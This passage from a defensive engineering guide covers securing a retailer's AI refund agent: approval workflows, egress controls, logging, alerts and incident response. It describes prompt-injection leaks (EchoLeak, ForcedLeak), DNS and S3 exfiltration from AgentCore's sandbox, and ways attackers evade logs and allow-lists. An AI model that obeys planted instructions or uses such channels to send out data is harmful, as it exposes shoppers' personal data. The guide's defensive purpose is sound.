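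Approval also has to fail closed, meaning no money is paid out if the approver doesn't answer or the system breaks. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For a refund, the safe default is to withhold payment and tell the shopper that a person will contact her. Some platform controls fail open instead. For example, AgentCore's rate limits let a request through when enforcement fails temporarily, which is sensible for managing traffic but would be wrong for an approval.

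The Dialogflow session may expire before staff answer, so the retailer should store the pending request outside the conversation. The assistant can tell the shopper that her refund is under review, and the retailer can email her the result. On AWS, Step Functions runs fixed workflows and can hold the payment until a person responds. AgentCore's gateway has had a connector for Step Functions since October 2026.

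The log should record who decided, when and why. The approver should log in to a system that the agent has no credentials for, so a hijacked agent can't approve its own request.

### How often people approve without checking

The best available measurements come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

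In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers saw every prompt but refused only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed. Blocking the commands they refused as well would have raised the total to only 943, or 89.6%.

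Anthropic ran this study to support a product that replaces most approval prompts, and people probably did worse in it than they would at work. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake had no consequences for them. The fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect differences between people who had short sessions and people who had long ones. Refund staff have a narrower task and better records than a programmer looking at an unfamiliar command. The retailer's exact percentages will therefore differ, but the study's are low enough that it shouldn't assume its own reviewers are careful.

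#### What reduces habitual approval

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some plans because they preferred a different approach, not because they had safety concerns. Still, people seem more willing to object to a whole plan than to its separate steps. The retailer can therefore ask staff to approve one complete resolution, such as "refund £240 and cancel the replacement", instead of showing them two prompts.

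The other main remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox as one way to avoid prompts, because code that can't reach anything valuable needs no approval. AWS recommends filtering out requests that break a policy before they reach a reviewer, as the refund function's coded checks already do.

People also switch prompts off when they get too many. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. The retailer's approvers should not be able to bypass approval or choose "don't ask again" for refunds.

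Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. This is compatible with its study, since making a few important decisions a day is different from clicking through a hundred.

### A hundred requests or eight

Suppose a careful check of one of the day's 100 refund requests takes three minutes.

| | Approve all 100 | Approve the 8 above £200 |
|---|---|---|
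| Staff time for careful checks | 5 hours a day | 24 minutes a day |
| Time per request if staff have 24 minutes | About 14 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Requests that come after 50 others that day | 50 | None |
| Shoppers who wait for a person | 100 | 8 |

Sending every request for human approval looks safer only if the retailer pays for five hours of attention and gets it. Reviewers who are also busy with other work may spend a few seconds on a £900 request because 60 small ones came before it. If refund staff tired as Anthropic's testers did, half of the full queue would fall in the range where people caught about 5% of dangerous requests.

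With the shorter queue, 92 small refunds a day don't need a person's approval. Each still has to pass the coded checks, and a daily cap limits the total. If small refunds average £40, they total £3,680 on a normal day. The retailer might set the cap at £5,000 and send any refunds beyond it to staff. Staff could also check five small refunds at random each day after payment, which would bring the total review time to 39 minutes. These checks would show whether dishonest claims were increasing, though they wouldn't recover much money.

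The retailer should change the £200 limit if the evidence for it changes. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue, and the retailer should also track the share of requests that staff refuse and how long they spend on each request. If staff approve everything within seconds, the retailer needs to find out whether all the requests are sound or nobody is reading them.

Weekends affect both the reviewers' workload and the choice of expiry time. If no one reviews refunds on Saturday or Sunday, 16 requests will be waiting on Monday morning and another 8 will arrive that day, for a total of 72 minutes of review. A 24-hour expiry would cancel Saturday's requests before anyone saw them. With the 72-hour expiry in the code, a request from Friday evening stays open until Monday, when the function will check the order again before paying.

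## Controlling what can leave

Refund staff can refuse a suspicious £450 payment, but by then a hijacked assistant may already have sent the shopper's name and address to a stranger. Staff don't approve outbound data before it is sent, so the retailer has to decide in advance where data may go. Security engineers call outbound traffic egress, and here the term covers every path by which data can leave, including a few that bypass the retailer's network.

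### The exits

| Exit | How data leaves | Main control | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Code or a tool sends data to an outside server | A firewall that allows only listed domains | Code that gives a false server name |
| Name lookup | Code asks for the address of a name that contains the data | A filter on lookups | Connections to a numeric address, which need no lookup |
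| Cloud storage | Code copies data into storage that an attacker owns | A network policy that allows only the company's own storage | Company storage that the attacker can already read |
| Webhook or integration | The platform passes the conversation to another program | A service perimeter | Some integrations, and whatever an approved program does next |
| Message tool | The agent emails or posts the data | Fixed recipients and templates | A recipient's account that the attacker controls |
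| Link or image in a reply | The user's browser requests an address that contains the data | A list of domains the browser may load from | Listed domains that outsiders can use or buy |

### Connections and name lookups

A firewall that filters by domain is the usual control on direct connections. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes using AWS Network Firewall this way for agents and tools on AgentCore. For encrypted traffic, such a firewall usually relies on the server name that a program sends when it connects. This works for ordinary tools, which send the true name, but an attacker's code can send an approved name while connecting somewhere else.

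Data can also leave through name lookups, which are easy to overlook. Before a program connects to a website, it asks a resolver for the site's numeric address through the domain name system (DNS). The resolver passes the query along to a server run by the domain's owner, which receives the full name. If code in the refund assistant looks up a name that begins with a shopper's postcode, the domain's owner learns the postcode even if every connection fails. Each part of a domain name can hold up to 63 characters, so a few lookups can carry a shopper's name and address. The domain's owner can also use the answers to send instructions back to the code.

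These DNS lookups bypass an ordinary firewall. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* explains that queries to the company's standard resolver do not pass through the path that Network Firewall inspects. AWS sells a separate filter, Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, which checks each name at the resolver.

Code that already knows an IP address can bypass a DNS filter by connecting without a lookup. AWS Samples' *Network architecture*, a worked example for AgentCore, leaves this gap open. It describes the gap as acceptable for a confused agent but not for a sophisticated attacker. It estimates that the DNS filter costs less than $1 a month and Network Firewall about $274 a month per endpoint.

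The refund assistant can avoid most of that expense if its network has no route to the internet. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, an agent connected to a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network in the customer's own account, has no such route by default. Direct connections to outside servers then fail whether the code uses a domain name or an IP address, but DNS lookups still need the filter.

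### AgentCore's Sandbox mode

AWS learned about the lookup problem from two research teams. AWS had described the Sandbox mode of AgentCore's code interpreter as "complete isolation with no external access". Unit 42 observes that customers who trust such a description often give the interpreter a more powerful role than they would give a tool with internet access.

Scripts in Sandbox mode could look up any public domain name. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes a two-way channel made of DNS queries and responses. An attacker could use it to run commands in the interpreter and copy files from any storage bucket that the interpreter's role could open. The attacker first had to get code into the interpreter, for example through prompt injection or a compromised version of one of its more than 270 third-party libraries.

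| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the flaw to AWS |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS releases a fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix; Unit 42 reports the same flaw |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides to change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 7 April 2026 | Unit 42 publishes its findings |
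| 15 April 2026 | AWS blocks the lookups |

AWS defended the original behaviour by saying that Sandbox mode needed lookups to reach S3, its storage service. That doesn't explain why scripts could also look up names outside S3, and the April fix showed that AWS could allow S3 lookups while blocking the others. An update at the top of BeyondTrust's article reports the fix, but the article's recommendations still describe the flaw as unfixed.

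#### The three modes now

In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala (2026) ran the same tests in all three network modes in one AWS region on 26 April 2026. The table combines his results with AWS's documentation and later work on S3.

| Mode | Direct connections | Name lookups | Exit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anywhere | Any name | All of them |
| Sandbox | S3 only | AWS names only | Anyone's S3 bucket |
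| VPC, no lookup filter | Whatever the customer's network allows | Any name | Lookups |
| VPC, with lookup filter and storage policy | Whatever the customer's network allows | Approved names | Misuse of approved destinations |

VPC mode needs the most care. Gebala's network had no route to the internet, and his attempts to connect to outside servers failed, but AWS's resolver still looked up outside names. When he added DNS Firewall and allowed only AWS names, those lookups failed too. He did not try to send data out through the lookups, but BeyondTrust and Unit 42 had already shown that open lookups are enough to do so. A customer who read the March disclosure and moved from Sandbox to VPC mode without adding the DNS filter would now be less protected against this attack than one who stayed in Sandbox mode.

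Gebala writes that AWS had already tightened Sandbox mode when Unit 42 published on 7 April. BeyondTrust dates the change to 15 April, which is better supported because the date comes from a dated record of the case and Gebala's test came later. He also suggests that Unit 42 may have been describing what is now Public mode, but this seems unlikely because Unit 42 found direct connections blocked, and Public mode allows them.

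Sandbox mode still lets data out through S3. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms the DNS fix but shows that code in the interpreter can read from and write to other companies' buckets, including an attacker's. AWS's *Resource management* lists S3 access as a feature of sandbox mode, so customers should not wait for a patch.

Gebala recommends narrowing the interpreter's role to defend against theft through S3. A narrow role limits what the code can collect, but Sonrai Security found that the code could reach external buckets even without a role, so it could still send out anything the agent had given it. The retailer can therefore run a script that receives only prices in Sandbox mode without a role, but should run one that receives names and addresses in VPC mode with both filters.

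The storage policy attaches to the VPC endpoint, which privately connects the customer's network to S3. AWS publishes an example policy that denies access to any bucket outside the customer's organization. Copied unchanged, it would probably also block the AWS-owned bucket from which AgentCore refreshes a container agent's image, so the policy needs an exception for that bucket.

AWS offers a ready-made compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which flags interpreters in Public or Sandbox mode. An interpreter in VPC mode passes even if its lookups are unfiltered. The rule also covers only interpreters that the customer has created. AWS supplies a built-in one too, which Gebala could see in the console but not in the list that AWS's API returned, so the retailer should look for it by hand.

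### What a service perimeter covers

The retailer's real agents run on Dialogflow CX, where Google operates the machines and the customer cannot install a filter on their lookups. The main egress control there is Google's service perimeter, VPC Service Controls. It protects only the services an administrator lists, so Google Cloud tells customers to include Dialogflow and any others they want to restrict, such as Storage and BigQuery.

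Inside a perimeter, Google blocks an agent's webhook calls unless they go to a function on Cloud Functions or Cloud Run in the same perimeter, or to a service that the customer has registered for private network access. This would stop someone with the stolen agency password from pointing the FAQ bot's webhook at an outside server.

The block covers the agent's call but not what the receiving function does next. Suppose the payments team writes a function that forwards each request to whatever address the request contains. The agent could call it legitimately, and the function would send the data out. Each function behind a webhook therefore needs its own fixed list of allowed destinations.

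Google exempts integrations from the perimeter, which leaves a larger gap. If the retailer uses an integration to connect the HR assistant to a staff chat application, the perimeter does not stop answers about salaries from reaching the company that runs the application. Anyone who can add an integration can therefore create a way for data to leave, so the retailer should grant that permission as sparingly as permission to add code.

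CX Agent Studio, the newer product, has more restrictions. According to Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Service Controls for CX Agent Studio*, tools and callbacks inside a perimeter cannot send requests to arbitrary web addresses. Google also blocks the product from saving audio recordings, conversation records or exported agents to storage outside the perimeter. The export restriction is useful because an exported agent contains the retailer's instructions and code.

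A perimeter works only if the provider has put the relevant machines inside it, and in the Rogue Agent case Google had left the code environment outside. When the retailer tests outbound access in its disposable project, it should also check for open DNS lookups by having the agent's code look up an ordinary outside domain name, a harmless test that Gebala used.

### Messages to the wrong person

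Network controls do little to stop data leaving through an email tool, because the retailer has approved its own mail service. If the model can choose the recipient, planted text can make the refund assistant email a shopper's order history to anyone, and the firewall will record a normal connection to the mail server.

The tool should take the recipient from the order record and the wording from a template, with blanks only for the item, amount and date. The model then controls whether a confirmation goes out, but not its recipient or any text outside those blanks. An attacker who has taken over a shopper's account could still redirect the confirmation by first changing her email address. The retailer can reduce that risk by requiring a fresh login for the change and notifying the old address.

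### Links and images: EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

A reply can leak data after leaving the retailer's systems. If a chat window displays images, planted text can make the model write an image address that contains the shopper's postcode. Her browser requests the image automatically, and whoever runs the image server receives the postcode. The request comes from her device, so it never crosses the retailer's firewall. An ordinary link can send the postcode the same way, but only if she clicks it.

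Websites can restrict automatic requests with a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images and other material. In 2025, researchers got around such a policy in two major products.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. Aim Security, which found it, showed that an outsider could email an employee planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and put some of that material into an image address, without the employee clicking on anything.

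Microsoft had two defences against this leak, and both failed. It removed outside links from replies, but its filter missed one way of writing them. Its content security policy allowed images only from listed domains, but some of those domains hosted Microsoft services that would fetch an outside address on request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to act, and it said no customers had been affected.

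ForcedLeak was a vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Noma Security found that an attacker could hide instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. According to The Hacker News (2025), the agent followed the hidden text along with its legitimate instructions, looked up sensitive customer details and sent them out through an image request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the vulnerability a severity score of 9.4.

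The image request succeeded because Salesforce's content security policy still listed a domain, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, whose registration had expired. Anyone could buy it and receive whatever browsers sent there. Noma told Salesforce Ben that without this gap, getting the data out "would have been impossible". That is probably true of the attack Noma built, but an agent that could also send email could have leaked the data that way.

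Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back control of the domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators now have to list every outside domain their agents need. This closes the original hole, but each customer must now maintain its own list, which can also contain expired domains.

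The browsers applied both policies correctly. Microsoft's list included services that would forward a request for anyone, and Salesforce's included a domain the company no longer owned. Data can leave AgentCore through S3 for a similar reason, since S3 is an approved destination where an attacker can also open an account. It therefore helps to ask who else can receive data at a domain before adding it to an allow-list.

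The refund assistant does not need to display images, and its web server can remove every web address from the model's text. When a shopper needs the returns page, the model picks "returns page" from a short list and the server inserts the link. In a staff chat application, the retailer has to remove addresses before sending the reply, because such applications often turn addresses into links automatically and may fetch a preview of the page before anyone clicks.

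### An egress policy for the refund assistant

A default-deny policy blocks everything the retailer has not specifically allowed. The version below assumes one outside destination, a courier's tracking service, so that the assistant can tell shoppers where a replacement is.

| Exit | Exception | Condition | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Order service and refund function | Private addresses inside the perimeter | Payments team lead | 30 September 2027 |
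| Connection | Courier's tracking service | Only from the tracking function, which sends a tracking number taken from the order record | Delivery manager | 31 March 2027, when the contract ends |
| Name lookup | The exact names of those three services | No wildcards | Cloud administrator | 31 March 2027 |
| Cloud storage | None | | | |
| Message | Refund confirmation | To the address on the order, from the template | Customer service manager | 30 September 2027 |
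| Link | Returns page and order page | The server inserts the whole address | Website manager | 30 September 2027 |
| Image | None | | | |

Suppose a courier's note contains planted instructions to send the shopper's address to an outsider, and the model follows them. The assistant cannot connect to the outsider's server or choose an email recipient. The web server deletes any image or link the model writes. The tracking function accepts an order number, checks that the order belongs to the shopper and looks up the tracking number itself, so the model cannot put an address in that request either.

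The assistant has to be able to reply to the user, so if the user is the attacker, egress rules can't stop the assistant from revealing any data it can access. Delegated access limits that data to the attacker's own orders.

On Dialogflow CX, the retailer can enforce the name lookup row only on functions it hosts in its own network. It has to ask Google which lookups are allowed from the machines that run the agent, then test the answer. On AWS, it could enforce the row with DNS Firewall, but all agents in one VPC share the same rules. If marketing added a domain for the FAQ bot, the refund assistant could reach it too, so the assistant should have its own VPC.

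Wildcards need the same caution. AWS Samples allows every name under `amazonaws.com` because AgentCore depends on several AWS services, but acknowledges that this is broad. The wildcard also covers any AWS customer's storage buckets. The endpoint policy would still block outside buckets, but the retailer could rely on it less by listing the exact service names.

#### Introducing and maintaining the policy

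A strict list can break an agent that already serves customers. AWS Samples recommends recording lookups for one or two weeks and adding any missing legitimate names before blocking any lookups. Two weeks of recording in October might miss a service the retailer uses only for January returns, so the payments team should also search its code for outside addresses. A new agent has no customers to disrupt, so it can start with blocking on.

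If the lookup filter itself fails, the retailer should block all lookups. Otherwise, malicious code already inside the agent could keep trying until a failure let its lookups through. AWS Samples lets all lookups through during a failure, because blocking them could end agent sessions that run for up to eight hours. The refund assistant's conversations are short. At 2,000 a day, an hour without lookups would disrupt about 83 of them on average, and shoppers could try again later.

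Each exception stops working on its expiry date unless the owner renews it. The owner should get a reminder 30 days earlier, because all refunds would stop if the refund function's exception expired unnoticed. To renew, the owner confirms that the assistant still uses the destination and that the same organization still controls it.

Expiry dates alone would not reliably prevent another ForcedLeak, because a domain can lapse the week after a review. A daily job should check the registration of every outside domain on the list and remove any that has expired or changed hands. The job should also check the retailer's own domains, including campaign sites that marketing no longer uses.

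## Detecting and containing a hijacked agent

Egress rules limit what an agent can send, but an attacker who has copied its credentials can use them from another machine, where the rules don't apply. The retailer then needs records that reveal the misuse and a rehearsed way to stop it. In August 2025, for example, an intruder used tokens held by a chatbot vendor to copy Salesforce data from hundreds of companies.

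### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift, sold by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It connects to those companies' business systems with OAuth tokens, which let one program act in another without a password. According to the *Trust Center*, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account, later reached Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens there. The intruder didn't need to trick the chatbot or edit its configuration.

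The dates below come from Salesloft, Google's threat intelligence team (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*) and Sophos (*Advisory*, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins |
| March to June | The intruder downloads code from Salesloft's GitHub account and adds a guest user |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder exports data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
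| 9 August | The intruder reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 27 and 28 August | Salesloft, then Google, warns that every Drift integration may be affected |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The intruder first counted the records in each Salesforce table, then exported them and searched the copies for passwords and keys to other systems. Customers therefore had to replace the Drift tokens and any secrets pasted into support cases. The intruder deleted the query jobs, but Larsen and colleagues report that the logs survived.

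Salesloft underestimated the breach in its first notice. On 20 August, it told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected, although the intruder had used Drift's email tokens eleven days earlier. Elastic, a software company, received no notification but investigated anyway and found one exposed email account. A customer whose vendor has been breached should revoke every credential the vendor holds, including those for connections the vendor believes are safe.

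On the day it revoked the tokens, Salesloft also asked administrators to reconnect Salesforce. The investigators' timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, so administrators who reconnected at once gave new tokens to a system that nobody had yet cleared. Salesloft has not reported that the intruder took any of the new tokens, but waiting would have been safer. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

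Salesloft's account and Google's are not fully independent, because Salesloft hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. Neither explains how the intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account. CyberScoop pointed out this gap in Salesloft's account in September 2025, and the investigation summary that Salesloft published later doesn't fill it.

### The records an investigator needs

If someone hijacks the refund assistant, an investigator will have to establish what changed, what the agent then did and where the data went. Neither platform records all of this by default.

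| Record | AgentCore by default | Dialogflow CX by default |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration change, with old and new content | Logs the creation of resources and edits to gateways | Keeps a change history with a comparison view |
| Tool call, with parameters and caller | Off | Off |
| Code or command run | Logs commands sent to a runtime, but not code sent to an interpreter | Did not log the code injected in Rogue Agent |
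| Outbound connection | Depends on the customer's own network logs | Google's side is out of the customer's view |
| Approval | The customer's own system | The customer's own system |

#### AWS

CloudTrail, AWS's record of calls to its services, logs the creation of AgentCore resources automatically. BeyondTrust explains that CloudTrail logs the use of those resources, such as running a command or opening an interpreter session, only after the customer turns on data events. Even then, an entry includes the caller, time, source address and target, but not the command itself.

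The text of the command may be in another log. AWS automatically creates a log group for each runtime and records submitted commands there. For a code interpreter, the customer has to set up log delivery, which stores both the code and its output. The managed browser provides only session metadata, so an investigator can see that someone used it but not what they did. In BeyondTrust's test, the interpreter's log contained the credentials that the test code had fetched, so very few people should be able to read such a log.

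Logging of tool calls that pass through AgentCore's gateway has a similar gap. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* lists these calls as data events, which are off by default. In the example logs in AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*, data events include the tool's name and details from the caller's login token, but AWS replaces the arguments and the result with "REDACTED". The log could show that the assistant called the refund tool for a particular login, but not whether it asked for £35 or £190.

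CloudTrail's built-in event history omits data events and keeps configuration events for only 90 days, which is too short for a slow intrusion. Salesloft detected the Drift breach 151 days after it began, so a 90-day record would have lost the first two months. The retailer should keep records of edits and identities for longer, perhaps 18 months, since Rogue Agent may have been open to attack for about 14 months. It can delete conversation text much sooner to protect shoppers' privacy. AWS charges extra for data events and suggests storing them in a separate account, which would also keep them out of reach of someone who had taken over the agent's account.

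#### Google

The Dialogflow change history that reviewers use is also the best record of edits to the retailer's agents, since Google Cloud says it covers all modifications. A program that reads the history gets less than the console shows, because the entries described in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* include the user, action, resource and time but not the content of the edit. Nightly drift detection would also miss an edit made and reversed the same morning. The retailer can recover most of this missing information with a job that reads the history every few minutes and exports the agent whenever a new entry appears.

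Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* distinguishes Admin Activity logs, which customers can't turn off, from Data Access logs, which are off until someone enables them. Dialogflow seems to record playbook edits in Data Access logs, because the search that Varonis recommends for past playbook updates looks for a Data Access type. If so, a customer who had never enabled those logs could not have used them to check for Rogue Agent. An administrator can turn them on for the Dialogflow API, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Logging field definitions* lists the caller's identity and address among the fields, though Google may redact some addresses.

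On Agent Platform, running code in a sandbox and adding events to a session also count as Data Access. Google's list of audited operations does not include updating a deployed agent, the step that gave XM Cyber's researchers the agent's credentials. The list may be incomplete, so the retailer should make a test update and check the audit log for it before moving an agent to the platform.

Conversation logs are a third kind of record, and the retailer has to enable them for each agent. Google Cloud's *Cloud logging* says they can include messages, replies and webhook calls. When a reply is too large for a log entry, Google drops the diagnostic details, so missing details don't prove that nothing happened.

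#### The retailer's own log

The refund function receives the actual values of every call, so it is the best place to log them. For each request, it should record the session ID, the verified customer, the calling account, the order, the item, the amount and the rule that allowed or refused the payment. Staff approvals should carry the same session ID. An investigator can then follow one conversation across the platform's records and the retailer's without guessing from timestamps which entries belong together.

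### A small set of alerts

Each alert should point to something an attacker would have to do, and the person who receives it should know what to check first.

| Alert | What an attacker may be doing | Harmless cause | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit in production, reversed within an hour | Running code and then hiding it | An administrator undoing a mistake | Is there an approved merge request? |
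| A service identity used from an unfamiliar address | Using copied credentials | The provider has moved the service | Does the provider list the address? |
| First contact with a new destination | Sending data out | A new release | Is the destination in the egress policy? |
| A command or shell in a production session | Taking credentials | A developer fixing a fault | Who ran it, and why? |
| One account reading far more records than usual | Copying a database | A report or a migration | Which program made the request? |
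| Someone turns off audit logs | Hiding later steps | An attempt to cut costs | Who approved it? |

The address alert would have suited the Drift breach. Salesloft publishes the addresses that Drift's servers use and tells customers to treat any successful connection that uses a Drift token from another address as suspect. The volume alert might have worked too, because one of the sample queries that Salesloft published could return up to 2,000 support cases at once. The refund assistant would take a whole day to look up that many orders at one per conversation.

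BeyondTrust suggests searching the command log for the metadata service's address. This is worth doing, but it would miss a command that disguised the address. Nobody should normally run commands in the retailer's production sessions, so an alert on any command is simpler and harder to evade.

Permiso, a security vendor, found that turning off audit logs across a Google Cloud organization produced a log entry naming the log types removed. The retailer should send that entry straight to a person, because later entries may never arrive.

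On AWS, an alert based on a standard CloudTrail search for denied requests would miss all the calls the gateway refuses, because the gateway puts its errors inside the response instead of in CloudTrail's usual error fields.

#### False alarms

The indicators that Google published for the Drift breach include the default user-agent strings of two common Python libraries. Alerting on every request with those strings would mostly flag a company's own scripts. They are useful evidence when the request also uses the Drift account and comes from an IP address that Salesloft doesn't list. The IP addresses in Google's indicators become less useful over time, since two of them belong to cloud providers that may later rent them to someone else.

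The alert for reversed edits should apply only in production, where only the release pipeline and two administrators can edit the agents. A reversed edit there should be rare enough to justify a phone call. In the test project, developers reverse edits all the time, so people would soon ignore the alert. The address alert should fire once for each new address. If it fired on every request, the refund assistant could generate 2,000 alerts in a day after Google moved a service.

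The retailer can limit how much time staff spend on false alerts. If each of the six alerts fires wrongly once a fortnight, staff will investigate three a week, which takes an hour at 20 minutes each. An alert that fires wrongly more often than that needs a narrower rule, because people who see the same harmless alert every morning will probably stop reading it. An alert may also stay silent because a log has stopped arriving, so the retailer should trigger each alert deliberately in its test project every month.

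### An exercise on the refund assistant

Suppose an attacker steals an administrator's login session. At 10:00, the attacker publishes a version of the refund assistant with an extra code block, then restores the old version at 10:12. An alert reaches the payments team at 10:15. By then the console looks normal, and the team doesn't yet know what the code did.

1. **Stop edits.** The second administrator suspends the stolen account, ends its sessions and blocks the release pipeline. This comes first because an attacker who can still edit could undo every later step. The stolen account could edit all three agents, so the block covers all of them.

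2. **Cut channels and tools.** At 10:25, the web server stops sending messages to the assistant and offers shoppers the ordinary returns form. The refund function and the order service start rejecting the assistant's account. Staff can still pay refunds by hand.

3. **Revoke tokens and sessions.** The team replaces every secret the assistant could use, including the courier's tracking key, and cancels its login tokens and chat sessions. Shoppers' delegated tokens expire by themselves within 15 minutes, now that no new conversations can start. Staff also recheck any refund request that has been waiting since 10:00.

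4. **Destroy the runtime.** The team first copies the logs and the change history to storage that the stolen account could not reach. It then has to get rid of the environment that ran the code, because reverting the configuration would have left Rogue Agent's program in place. On Dialogflow, Google runs that environment and the retailer can't delete it. The retailer can ask Google to discard it and, without waiting for an answer, abandon the old agent.

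5. **Redeploy a known version.** The team builds the assistant from the last approved files in Git, in a new project with a new service account. It avoids Dialogflow's automatic backups. Google Cloud makes these periodically when an agent has changed, so the latest one might contain the attacker's version. That backup is good evidence but a bad thing to restore.

6. **Check the other agents.** The team searches the FAQ bot, the HR assistant and the functions behind their tools for the same account, address and destinations. It looks back well before 10:00, since the attacker may have tried a quieter agent first.

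7. **Inform those affected.** The retailer tells shoppers what the attacker may have seen and warns them about any message that asked for a password. A UK retailer generally has 72 hours from learning of a reportable breach to notify the regulator, so someone should start on this while the technical work continues.

The number of people to inform depends on the logs. If conversations were spread evenly over the day, about 17 took place before the attacker restored the old version, and about 35 before the chat window closed. The retailer should use the larger number unless it can show that the code stopped running at 10:12. Without conversation logs, it might have to warn all 2,000 of the day's shoppers.

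On AgentCore, the fourth step is more direct because the customer can delete the agent's runtime, which also invalidates its session IDs. The team has to check the agent's long-term memory separately before connecting it to the rebuilt agent.

The order can change with the attack. If the assistant is paying out money, someone should disable the refund tool first. If an attacker is using stolen tokens from outside, as in the Drift breach, revoking them comes first, because closing the chat window achieves little. Palo Alto Networks, an affected customer, disconnected Drift from Salesforce before it began investigating, according to its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025). Disconnecting first is usually the right choice for a chatbot, because the retailer can reconnect it later but can't take back data that has been copied.

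A rehearsal tends to expose small obstacles. Google's ordinary Logs Viewer role does not give access to Data Access logs in their default location, so the person on call may open the console and not find them. The second administrator may be on holiday, or may not know who is allowed to close the chat window during a sale. The retailer should assign that authority in writing to someone who is on duty whenever the assistant is running.

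## The architecture as a checklist

The person on duty can stop a hijacked refund assistant more easily if the rest of the system already confines it. The design below combines the controls for that assistant on Dialogflow CX and follows the £35 kettle refund from the chat window to the payment.

### The refund assistant from channel to back end

The refund assistant runs in its own Google Cloud project, inside a service perimeter. When the shopper logs in on the retailer's website, the web server creates a random session ID and records that it belongs to her. The server sends her message to the platform using an account that can open conversations only with this agent. Each request specifies the approved production environment.

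A filter catches crude injection attempts before the model reads the message. The model can look up the order in fields the retailer's systems wrote, read the courier's note through a separate tool, or open the refund form. After the shopper taps "kettle, £35", the model can request that refund. The assistant uses no code blocks, because the refund function can do the arithmetic on a service the retailer controls.

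The assistant calls the order service and the refund function from its own account, with a short-lived token that identifies the shopper. The order service returns only her orders. The refund function checks the item, the amount and her choice on the form, then refunds the money to her original card. It holds refunds above £200, and any beyond the £5,000 daily cap, for staff to approve in a system the assistant can't log in to.

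The web server strips links and images from the model's reply and adds its own sentence confirming the £35. The assistant and its functions can connect only to destinations on a dated list. Every component logs the session ID, and the platform team stores the logs where neither the assistant nor its editors can alter them.

To change the assistant, a developer edits a copy in the test project, a colleague reviews the change in Git, and the release pipeline publishes it.

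### The full checklist for the refund assistant

The Frontier Model Forum recommends writing security guidance for each party according to the layers it controls. In the tables below, the provider is Google, the platform team is the retailer's two cloud administrators, and the agent team is the three payments developers. The retailer can't carry out the provider's items, but the platform team still has to ask about them and test the answers.

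Where possible, each check attempts the forbidden action instead of reading a setting. A setting can look right in the console while the control behind it fails, as the perimeter did for code blocks.

#### Choosing a platform

| Control | Owner | How to verify it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what each edit permission can affect | Platform team | Apply the containment test to every operation, including imports and restores | The completed table, with dates |
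| Separate each agent's code from other agents' code | Provider | Store a random word through one agent and look for it from another | Test results and the provider's written answer |
| Keep the code environment inside the perimeter | Provider | Try an outside connection and an outside name lookup | Test results, repeated after major releases |
| Tell customers about fixed flaws | Provider | Look for past flaws in the bulletins, release notes and CVE catalogue | The contract clause, or a list of the notices someone reads |

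#### Building

| Control | Owner | How to verify it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own project | Platform team | Sign in as an FAQ bot editor and try to open the refund assistant | Exported access policies |
| Give each agent its own account with narrow rights | Platform team | Call the refund function from the FAQ bot | The refused call and a list of each account's rights |
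| Take the user's identity from a verified login | Agent team | Send another customer's number from a browser | Test results for each release |
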